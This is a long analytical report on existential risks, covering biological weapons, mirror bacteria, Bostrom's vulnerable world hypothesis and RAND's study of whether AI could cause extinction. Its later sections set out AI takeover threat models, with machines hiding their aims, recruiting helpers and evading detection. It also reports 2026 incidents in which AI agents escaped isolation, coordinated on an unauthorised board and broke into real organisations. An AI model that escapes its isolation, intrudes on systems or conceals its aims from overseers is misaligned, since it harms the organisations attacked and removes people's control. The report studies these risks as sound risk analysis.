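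An influenza pandemic that began in 1977 shows how much harm a disease can do when it does spread. By one estimate, it killed about 700,000 people. The strain was almost identical to one that had disappeared some twenty years earlier, which suggests that it had been stored frozen. Most specialists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong, though there is no good evidence of a weapons programme.

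The Soviet case therefore counts against assuming that states will obey a ban on biological weapons because the weapons are useless, or that professionals will keep them contained. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the programme served a government that wanted to survive.

### Aum Shinrikyo

By 1995 the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had some 10,000 followers in Japan, and it had science graduates, laboratories and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo. None of these attempts is known to have killed anyone, and for years hardly anyone outside the group knew about them. Its nerve-agent attacks, by contrast, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway the following March.

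In 2011 Richard Danzig and colleagues published a study of Aum's weapons work that drew on interviews with imprisoned members. The biological program failed because of poor skills, haste and bad management. Aum's leaders picked people for loyalty, and projects changed with the guru's moods. Optimists conclude that money and ill will are not enough to make a biological weapon work. A pessimist would reply that Aum's failings were ordinary ones that another group might not share, and that Aum was free to keep trying. After the Matsumoto attack, the police spent months suspecting a nearby resident whose wife was among the victims.

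Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted deaths on an enormous scale but not extinction, although people often cite the group as the clearest case of one that wanted to end the world. He preached that a final war was coming and that his followers would survive it and build a new society. The group was also concerned about the police, and it attacked the subway partly to disrupt a raid it was expecting.

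### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Several of the scientists had previously regarded making one as a long-term goal. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" amino acids, and the sugars in its DNA are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

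Some of the scientists explained their fears in Think Global Health. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognise or clear a mirror bacterium. Outside the body, viruses and amoebae that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then multiply in soil and water like an invasive species and go on infecting people, animals and possibly plants. Its critics consider it a possible danger to most life because it would exploit a weakness that almost all hosts share, whereas ordinary pathogens have adapted to particular hosts.

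If they are right, isolation would protect communities much less. A disease that depends on human contact dies out when it has no one left to infect, but one that lives in the environment can keep coming back. An island that turned away ships might still be unable to keep a bacterium out of its soil or protect its crops. In a similar case among amphibians, a fungus that infects many species and survives in water has driven as many as 90 of them to extinction, although some biologists dispute that count.

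But the case is theoretical at almost every step. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the organism to infect ordinary cells. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that some participants at a September 2025 workshop said there was too little evidence to assess the threat and that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making such an organism. The workshop did not try to reach a consensus. The evidence supports treating the danger as serious, but nobody can yet put a useful probability on it.

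In response, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar, California, in February 2025 and signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would be safe. A conference in Paris followed in June. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international safeguards well before anyone can make such an organism. Almost everyone involved wants work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because they can't reproduce and could be useful as long-lasting medicines.

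The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to enforce restraint. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because containment might be impossible afterwards and there would be few reliable warning signs. They want the United States to work with China and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the science adviser Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow red lines to global frameworks that try to foresee every danger.

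A ban should be easier to agree on than nuclear disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nuclear weapons already existed when scientists raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away and seem to offer little benefit. But the Soviet example is a reason not to rely on this too much. Kalra and colleagues warn that some people might go ahead because they reject the scientists' concerns, think they can control the risk, or imagine that the organism would make a controllable weapon. In 2025 the scientists who published the warning in *Science* knew of nobody who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life, but Kalra and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell.

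### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Mirror bacteria are an example of a wider worry that science might eventually produce something humanity cannot survive inventing. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that in advance.

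Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no authority can reliably settle disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He describes four types of vulnerability.

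| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | Many people each gain from an act that does slight damage | A much more severe version of global warming |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people go ahead in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

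The scheme covers most kinds of human self-destruction, including some that involve no weapon. The Cold War arms race was a mild version of type 2a. An easily copied pathogen would be type 1, as would mirror bacteria if a small group could make them. Mirror bacteria would be type 0 if well-meaning scientists had created them without seeing the danger.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people today, so his vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if no technology could ever kill everyone. The hypothesis is hard to test because each year without a disaster is consistent with there being a devastating technology that nobody has discovered yet. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true.

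The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the idea that inventors cannot foresee what they will discover. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can avoid the dangerous ones. Mirror bacteria are good evidence for this view, since biologists identified the danger at least a decade before anyone could create them. Bostrom accepts part of the point, because he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be impossible if every invention were a complete surprise. But a map would not have stopped the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons, since it knew what it was making.

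### How rare omnicidal actors are

An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants to kill everyone. For example, one of the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine High School shooting wrote in his journal about wanting to kill all of humanity. People who also had a realistic way to do it are much harder to find.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and could not be deterred. There are no direct data, but airline pilots are a rough comparison, because they can kill hundreds of people along with themselves. Investigators have attributed at least three airliner crashes since 1999 to deliberate acts by a pilot, out of several hundred thousand airline pilots who worked in that time. This suggests a rate nearer one in 100,000 than one in a million, so Bostrom's figure is not absurd. But most of these pilots apparently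 wanted to die and did not care who died with them. Wanting to kill all of humanity, including one's own family, is surely rarer, though nobody knows by how much.

The danger depends on how many people are able to kill everyone and how many want to. The table gives the chance that at least one capable person is willing, assuming that ability and willingness are unrelated.

| People able to do it | If 1 in a million is willing | If 1 in 100 million is willing |
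|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% |

Very few people want to kill everyone, which offers real protection while only a few thousand specialists have the ability to do it. That protection ends if the technology becomes easy enough for millions to use. The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving in that direction. He has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive with guns, germs, computers or anything else. This is a fair challenge to confident claims of a trend, but such data would mostly record past harm, so they could miss a new ability until somebody used it.

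Bostrom argues that reducing the number of would-be destroyers would not help much, because nobody knows whether a future technology would need one such person or many thousands to devastate civilisation. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. Halving is a change of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number of people needed is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of three orders of magnitude, that change removes 10% of the risk, and if the range is six orders, it removes 5%. But this estimate does not apply to a technology that only a few specialists can use. If 10,000 people are capable of using it and one person in a million is willing, halving the share of willing people halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. Bostrom therefore supports screening laboratory staff in the first years after a dangerous discovery.

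Deterrence is a weak defence against people like this. The threat of retaliation can restrain a government because its leaders want to live and to have a country left to rule, but it means nothing to someone who intends to die with everyone else. Bostrom concludes that if a technology were destructive enough, deterrence would be inadequate even if every culprit were certain to be caught. Still, even an apocalyptic group may need to avoid arrest until it finishes its work, as Aum's fear of a police raid shows. The group's suppliers, technicians and less committed members may still fear punishment, and any of them could go to the police. These pressures matter less if one person can do everything alone.

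### The objection to surveillance

Since deterrence would fail, Bostrom considers stopping people before they act. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He adds that it would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so states might need to have it ready beforehand.

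Bostrom offers no overall judgement on whether to build the system, and he lists its dangers. A despotic government could use it to crush any opposition, and a world government that fell under a bad ideology might never allow a better one to emerge, so the system could itself cause an existential catastrophe.

Mistakes would also be common. If one person in a million were a would-be mass murderer, there would be about 8,200 in the world. Software that wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else each year would flag 8.2 million innocent people, about a thousand for every would-be murderer. Officers could check most of these cases, but frightened governments might arrest people first. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

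Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people that surveillance is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about how people become radicalised. If surveillance stopped 90% of attacks, the number of would-be attackers would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit, though it would only have to double if surveillance stopped half.

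Surveillance of citizens also does nothing to restrain the governments that run it. The Soviet Union watched its people more closely than almost any other state, and it used the same secrecy and control to hide Biopreparat. Bostrom accepts that better policing might make dangers between states worse, so he also considers stronger global government. A safer first step is to watch a few dangerous activities closely, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, as The Straits Times article suggests.

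### The Doomsday Machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer with sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions in the country, the computer would set the device off without human approval. Kahn supposed that it might cost $10 billion, but he opposed building it.

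The idea tested how far deterrence could go. Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The machine does very well on the first four. No enemy could hope to destroy it in a surprise attack or count on a president losing his nerve. But nobody could call it back after a mistake, and a single failure would kill its owners along with everyone else. If such a machine had a 0.1% chance each year of going off by accident, it would have about a 5% chance of doing so within fifty years.

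No state is known to have built a doomsday machine, probably because a government would gain almost nothing from one. A country whose submarines can already destroy an attacker's cities would not become much more frightening by threatening to kill everyone else as well. The threat would also be hard to believe in any dispute short of nuclear war, and allies would object to a machine that might kill them because of an error. Kahn found that nearly everyone rejected the idea, apart from a few scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as strong as possible. Technical difficulty may not have been decisive, since Leo Szilard's cobalt bomb suggested one possible method as early as 1950.

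Like the machine, the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee retaliation, but it fired only ordinary missiles. The Soviets also kept it secret for years, although a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* had already satirized this mistake.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst who worked on American nuclear war plans, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the two superpowers had built one anyway. They kept large arsenals on alert, and smoke from the fires these weapons would start could starve most of humanity. He is right about the danger of accidents and about planners ignoring the smoke. But judging by the famine studies, a war fought with these arsenals would probably leave hundreds of millions of people alive, whereas Kahn's machine would kill everyone.

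## The same weapons in the hands of a machine

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the team, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked only whether a machine could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they ignored any outcome short of complete extinction.

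The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis fairly easy to defend, because a route to extinction that might work does not refute it unless someone can show that the route would work. The findings on the individual weapons are therefore more informative than the overall conclusion.

### Three ways to kill everyone

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the team considered that AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI system could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could break into the control systems. None of these changes what the warheads do when they explode. Even if a machine fired all of them, Vermeer expects some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. If the machine aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would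 still produce less soot than the asteroid that helped to kill the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

Even without more warheads, a machine trying to kill everyone could choose targets that no government would, such as New Zealand's ports and the grain stores of Australia and Argentina. This would make the famine worse than in any published simulation.

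The team was less reassuring about pathogens. It judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to infect or kill in some other way. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team formally concluded that it could not determine whether such an attack is a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

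The third route is to overheat the planet deliberately. Vermeer's team thought people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

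That figure may be too low. Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulator in electrical equipment, is one of the most powerful greenhouse gases known. Releasing 300 million tonnes of it would add about 12 parts per billion to the atmosphere and trap roughly 6.6 extra watts per square metre, compared with about 3.9 for a doubling of carbon dioxide. If each doubling warms the Earth by 3 °C, the gas would warm it by about 5 °C. That would be disastrous, but people could still live in the far north and south. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take more gas, a more effective mixture, or a climate that responds more strongly than most scientists expect.

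It would also be hard to make that much gas in secret. The world now emits about 9,000 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year, so 300 million tonnes is more than 30,000 years of emissions at the current rate. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements alone that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Even if a machine stored its gas to release all at once, a stockpile of 300 million tonnes that leaked just 0.1% a year would emit more than twenty times as much gas as the CFC-11 release.

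According to The Sociable, the RAND study calls deliberate overheating a true extinction threat that might refute the study's hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would help to cause it. A determined group of people with enough chemical plants could also cause it. Whether a machine is involved therefore matters least in the scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis.

The team also considered combinations of threats. A disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

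### Four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that a machine would need four things to wipe out humanity. It would need extinction as an objective and control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without people to maintain it, because society would begin to collapse before everyone was dead. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

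The first requirement, intent, is the most doubtful. The sailors who brought rats and pigs to Mauritius did not intend to exterminate the dodo, and a machine that covered farmland with power stations could starve people just as unintentionally. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent is convincing for the three weapons it studied, since each needs deliberate follow-up, but it doesn't extend to a slow loss of land and food. However, people, unlike dodos, would notice that they were losing their farms and organise a defence, so the machine would at least have to aim at defeating them.

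Sienicki and Sienicki give a different list for a system acting on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The list doesn't include an aim of extinction. It covers the defenders as well as the machine, which is an advantage because whether a system can take over a power grid depends partly on how well the grid's operators protect it.

A machine also would not have to start with all four capabilities, because it could use one to gain another. If it were good at persuasion, it could talk people into giving it access to factories, and it could use the factories to build the robots it needed to manage without people. Multiplying four separate probabilities would therefore understate the risk, so RAND's list is more useful for deciding what to watch than for calculating odds.

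### Pursuing the survivors

A nuclear war stops when the people fighting it are dead, have used up their weapons or have agreed to stop. Nobody then hunts down the survivors in remote places such as Patagonia, but a machine trying to kill everyone could. This is the main difference a machine would make, since the weapons' physical effects would be the same.

Rodriguez's calculation that at least one of 800 scattered groups would probably survive depended on their fates being independent. Suppose instead that a machine searches for the groups, and that each search has a 90% chance of finding and killing each remaining group.

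| Searches | Groups left on average | Chance that no group is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 99% |

A war is like the first row because it can be extremely destructive and still leave dozens of groups alive. The later rows assume that each search has an independent chance of success. A group that one search missed because it lives in a cave will probably escape the next one too, and if even one group is impossible to find, no number of searches will reach everyone. But people who hide that well would struggle to farm, fish or meet anyone else, so they would face the dangers of a small, isolated population.

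People have also hunted down survivors, most systematically in genocides, but those killers meant to live on afterwards among their own kind. A human organisation that wanted to kill everyone would need thousands of members to search the world, and it would have to kill them too. A machine wouldn't have this problem if it could do the work without people.

No present AI system could keep running without people. The RAND study describes AI spreading a virus by drone and notes that the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and the most advanced chips are made with machines that one Dutch company, ASML, builds from the parts of thousands of suppliers. A system that attacked too early would lose its electricity within days or weeks, so its attack, like a war, would end before everyone was dead.

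Robots could remove this limit. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. It sees a systemic vulnerability if very capable AI is combined with mobile, dexterous robots that carry their own computers. It expects the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce those risks if properly applied. The machine would also need robots that could run a chip factory, and robots that can stack shelves or clean a hospital are still a long way from that.

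### The argument from surrender

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to the study a month later. Its *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that the team asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, and the rest of the population surrenders. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, a little over 0.01% of the country's nine million, before the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that once a machine has control, it can bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

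The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. Many wars and epidemics have killed more, so if that many deaths were enough to force a surrender, the numbers in the RAND study would matter much less.

The Observatory also objects that a superintelligent machine would not be limited to the three weapons RAND chose. The objection is reasonable, since a list of the worst biological dangers drawn up in 2023 would probably have left out mirror bacteria. But the objection does not affect the findings on those three weapons, because intelligence does not make a warhead's blast any larger.

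The Dutch case supports the Observatory's second step better than its first. During the occupation, the Germans murdered more than 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, and the careful population registers kept by Dutch officials made this much easier. Control made later killing possible on a scale that the invasion had not. Yet around 16,000 Jews survived in hiding, in a small, flat and crowded country, because other people sheltered them. Finding everyone is hard even for an occupier with lists of names, though people hiding from a machine trying to kill everyone could not rely on neighbours who were safe themselves.

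The first step is weaker because surrender depends on more than the number of deaths. By the time the bombs fell on Rotterdam, German troops were already fighting in the city, the queen and her ministers had left for London, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, which as a share of the population was about seven times the Dutch toll. Britain fought on because the German army could not cross the Channel. A machine would need robots or human allies to do the job of that army.

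People also surrender because they expect to live. If they knew that a machine meant to kill them all, they would gain nothing by giving up. A machine trying to cause extinction would therefore have to hide its aim until it was secure, which would require RAND's third capability even on the Observatory's account.

The Existential Risk Observatory suggests several ways a machine might win control, such as using the media to persuade people not to resist, or stealing money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to hire people to do its work. The Observatory admits that this is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it. One reader objected that the Observatory's reply to RAND had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone. RAND and the Observatory are examining different parts of one argument. RAND asks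 how hard it is to kill everyone while people can still resist, and the Observatory asks what a machine could do once they have stopped. Neither shows how likely a machine is to end that resistance.

RAND has since studied the struggle in between. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response. An exercise like this can show how officials behave under pressure, but not whether a real machine would win, because the designers decide beforehand what the machine can do.

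Control might also pass to machines through gradual delegation, without any fighting. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of control, since people may keep the power to overrule or replace the systems. This route avoids the problem of surrender, but it takes time, during which people could notice and change course.

A machine in control might have no reason to kill anyone. Killing people would be self-defeating while it still needed them to run power stations and make spare parts. Once it had robots for this, people would be less useful, but they might also be no threat. It might still kill them to stop them from building a rival machine or trying to regain control, or to take their farmland, which covers more than a third of the world's land. A machine that could get its energy and materials from space would give up very little by leaving that land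 alone. One confined to the Earth would give up more, but it could still spare a few million people with little loss, so a takeover might not end in extinction.

### The agents of 2026

Vermeer's team published its study before there was much evidence of AI agents attacking real targets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

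As for the first of RAND's capabilities, the agents in the incident showed no sign of aiming to harm people. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the program that scored their test worked. The incident is still a small real example of the mechanism in the standard takeover story, because the agents broke into a company while pursuing a goal unrelated to harming it. But trying to understand a scoring program is very far from trying to control the world, and the incident doesn't show that one leads to the other.

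The attack is stronger evidence about the second capability, though only for computers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Getting into a company's servers is a necessary step towards taking over machinery connected to them. But missile forces keep their launch systems off the internet and need officers to carry out orders. Chemical plants need deliveries, operators and maintenance. None of the 2026 incidents gave a machine lasting control of anything physical.

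The best evidence on persuasion comes from a June preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI systems they tested were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence than opinion changes reported in a survey, because the donors gave something up. The result also makes the Observatory's idea of a machine that recruits helpers more credible. But giving money is lawful and has a limited cost, so it is weak evidence of whether someone would help with mass murder, or would keep helping after friends, colleagues and the police had raised doubts.

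The third capability also requires secrecy, which gets harder as the number of helpers grows. If each helper has a 0.5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that it stays secret is 61% with 100 helpers and less than 1% with 1,000. A machine could improve these odds by giving each person a harmless-looking part of the job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not stay hidden for long. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. But people can only study the operations they discover, so this quick detection does not show that others would be caught as fast.

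There is no comparable evidence for the fourth capability. All the agents ran on computers that people powered, cooled and repaired, and OpenAI contained its agents once it knew what they had done. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The experts published it in February, before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack weakens any assumption that developers can keep their agents isolated, but it does not overturn the experts' finding, because people never came close to permanently losing control of anything.

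Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing what AI systems can do with people's ability to monitor, restrain and interrupt them. They call the difference the capability–control gap and concede that there is no agreed way to measure either side. They argue that even a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. In July the safeguards stopped the attack only after it had begun. That is a bad result for a company testing its own product, but a takeover would require a much longer series of failures.

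### War and takeover side by side

People would get different kinds of warning of the two dangers. A president may have only a few minutes to judge whether missiles are on their way, but a crisis usually builds in public for days or months. After a war, distant countries would have some time to ration food before their stores ran out. Warnings of a takeover could begin years ahead, and the incidents of 2026 may be early examples. But the last stage might come without warning, since a machine that needed secrecy would avoid alarming people until they could no longer stop it.

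The prospects for recovery differ even more. Survivors of a nuclear war would struggle with cold, hunger and one another, but nothing would be working to prevent their recovery, as a machine could after a takeover. Eight billion well-fed people under such a machine might have less chance of regaining control of their future than a few thousand farmers after a war. If the machine broke down, however, its surviving victims would be in much the same position as the survivors of a war.

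ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that any event extreme enough to cause extinction has been either very improbable historically or unprecedented. The table's entries for war are based on real arsenals, past famines and climate models, while those for takeover are based mostly on reasoning about machines that do not yet exist.

| | Nuclear war | Machine takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To defeat or deter an enemy; almost never extinction | Whatever objective the machine has; extinction may be a means, a by-product or no part of it |
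| Stopping point | When the fighters are dead, out of weapons or ready to negotiate | When the machine has what it needs, breaks down or loses to people |
| Survivors | Probably hundreds of millions or more, mainly far from the targets | Anywhere from nobody to everyone; remoteness protects people less if the machine searches for them |
| Warning time | Minutes for an attack, often days or months for the crisis before it | Possibly years of early signs, then perhaps none before control is lost |
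| Chance of recovery | Good if enough people survive, though it could take centuries or longer | Poor while the machine lasts and opposes it; similar to recovery after a war if the machine fails |

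## Human weapons used with the help of AI

In many of the cases that now concern military analysts, AI has no goals of its own, unlike the machines in the previous section's takeover scenarios. People still decide whether to fire a missile or release a pathogen, but AI changes what they know, how long they have to think, or what they can make.

AI is then a risk factor, because it changes the chance of a catastrophe but does not kill people directly. The argument about survivors mostly still applies. Suppose again that nuclear war has a 1% chance each year and that one such war in a hundred would kill everyone. If AI raised the yearly chance of war to 1.5%, the chance of going a century without one would fall from 37% to 22%. The yearly chance of extinction would rise from 0.01% to 0.015%.

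The people who can reduce the danger are also different. An AI company can test whether its model tries to escape, but defence ministries and legislatures are the ones who can decide how long a president waits before answering a warning, or whether an officer may overrule a computer. They still need the companies, which build most of the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, states that officials often don't know what current models can do, and developers often don't know how nuclear forces work.

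### How AI could bring a nuclear war closer

The main arguments predate today's language models. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops at which RAND asked nuclear specialists and AI researchers to imagine the world of 2040. Some experts, labelled Complacents, thought a machine able to upset the nuclear balance would be too hard to build. Alarmists thought engineers might well build one and that nobody should let it near nuclear weapons. Subversionists were more interested in how an enemy could trick it.

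In a 2023 chapter, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke described six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. They also used an existing classification of the routes to war, which the table lists with examples.

| Route | What happens | How AI could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A state attacks because it sees an advantage | Software seems to show where an enemy hides its missiles |
| Inadvertent | A leader acts on false information | A warning system mistakes something harmless for an attack |
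| Catalytic | A third party provokes two others into fighting | Forged evidence, or a cyberattack that seems to come from the rival |
| Accidental | Weapons are fired without a properly informed decision | Operators misunderstand what an automated system is doing |

Speed makes most of these risks worse. One panelist at the Federation's meeting pointed out that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomats and officers who have to talk to one another have time to find mistakes. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, and AI-guided hypersonic gliders cut this to less than ten minutes by manoeuvring around sensors. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for the United States and Russia, whose satellites can detect the heat of a launch whatever the glider does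 later. It is more realistic for a country that relies on ground radar.

Better software might have recognised the sunlight that Soviet satellites reported as missiles in 1983. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote a background paper for the Federation's meeting, thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is modest compared with the risk from today's partly automated systems. But people may trust a better machine too much. If the old system gives a false alarm every ten years and officers believe one in a thousand, the yearly chance that they act on a false alarm is 1 in 10,000. If a new system gives one only every twenty years but officers believe one in a hundred, that chance rises to 1 in 2,000.

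AI advice on nuclear decisions raises a similar problem. American presidents already have a binder of nuclear options, known as the Black Book. Long imagines putting it on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then information the president seems to want but has not asked for, and finally recommendations. Each step might be reasonable by itself, but he thinks each probably adds risk. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect an AI adviser for at least some nuclear decisions by 2040. A reliable adviser could reduce human error, but many of the experts they consulted feared that an enemy would hack it or tamper with its data.

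Fake evidence could mislead leaders without anyone tampering with any military system. AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them. A forged video of a foreign president announcing an attack could persuade a frightened government that an ambiguous radar signal showed a real attack. A third country might forge the video for that purpose.

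AI could also help attackers break into the networks that carry warnings and orders. In 2023 Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. The break-in at Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can carry out a real intrusion, though against a target much less well protected than a missile force. An intruder might cause a crisis without reaching the launch controls, because some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack meant to blind an army could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

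The last danger concerns submarines and mobile missiles, which deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them to destroy them. Maas and colleagues suggest that cheap naval drones could track submarines and make a first strike more tempting. The attacker would need to be nearly certain of finding each launcher. If there are ten launchers and it has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has a 35% chance of finding them all. With a hundred launchers, even a 99% chance of finding each one gives only a 37% chance of finding them all.

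But a government that owns those launchers cannot be sure of the attacker's figures. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Its owner may overestimate it, while the country being tracked has a reason to fire before losing its weapons. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether such a system would work. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could find the launchers. A second group, which included an expert on software that generates fake data, thought the defender could always fool the AI.

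Fear of losing the ability to retaliate can lead countries to build new weapons. Geist and Lohn give the example of Status-6, Russia's giant underwater weapon, which they see as a response to American missile defences and precision weapons. Status-6 has to navigate the ocean on its own because radio contact is difficult under water.

### How AI could make war less likely

The specialists at the Federation's meeting listed eight uses for AI in a nuclear force: research, monitoring, advice on decisions, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and directing an attack. They saw less danger in research and potentially extreme danger in advice on decisions. Long thinks AI could safely predict when equipment will fail and keep track of weapons. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country, and better records might have prevented that.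 AI could also keep communications working after an attack, so that an order to stop firing could get through.

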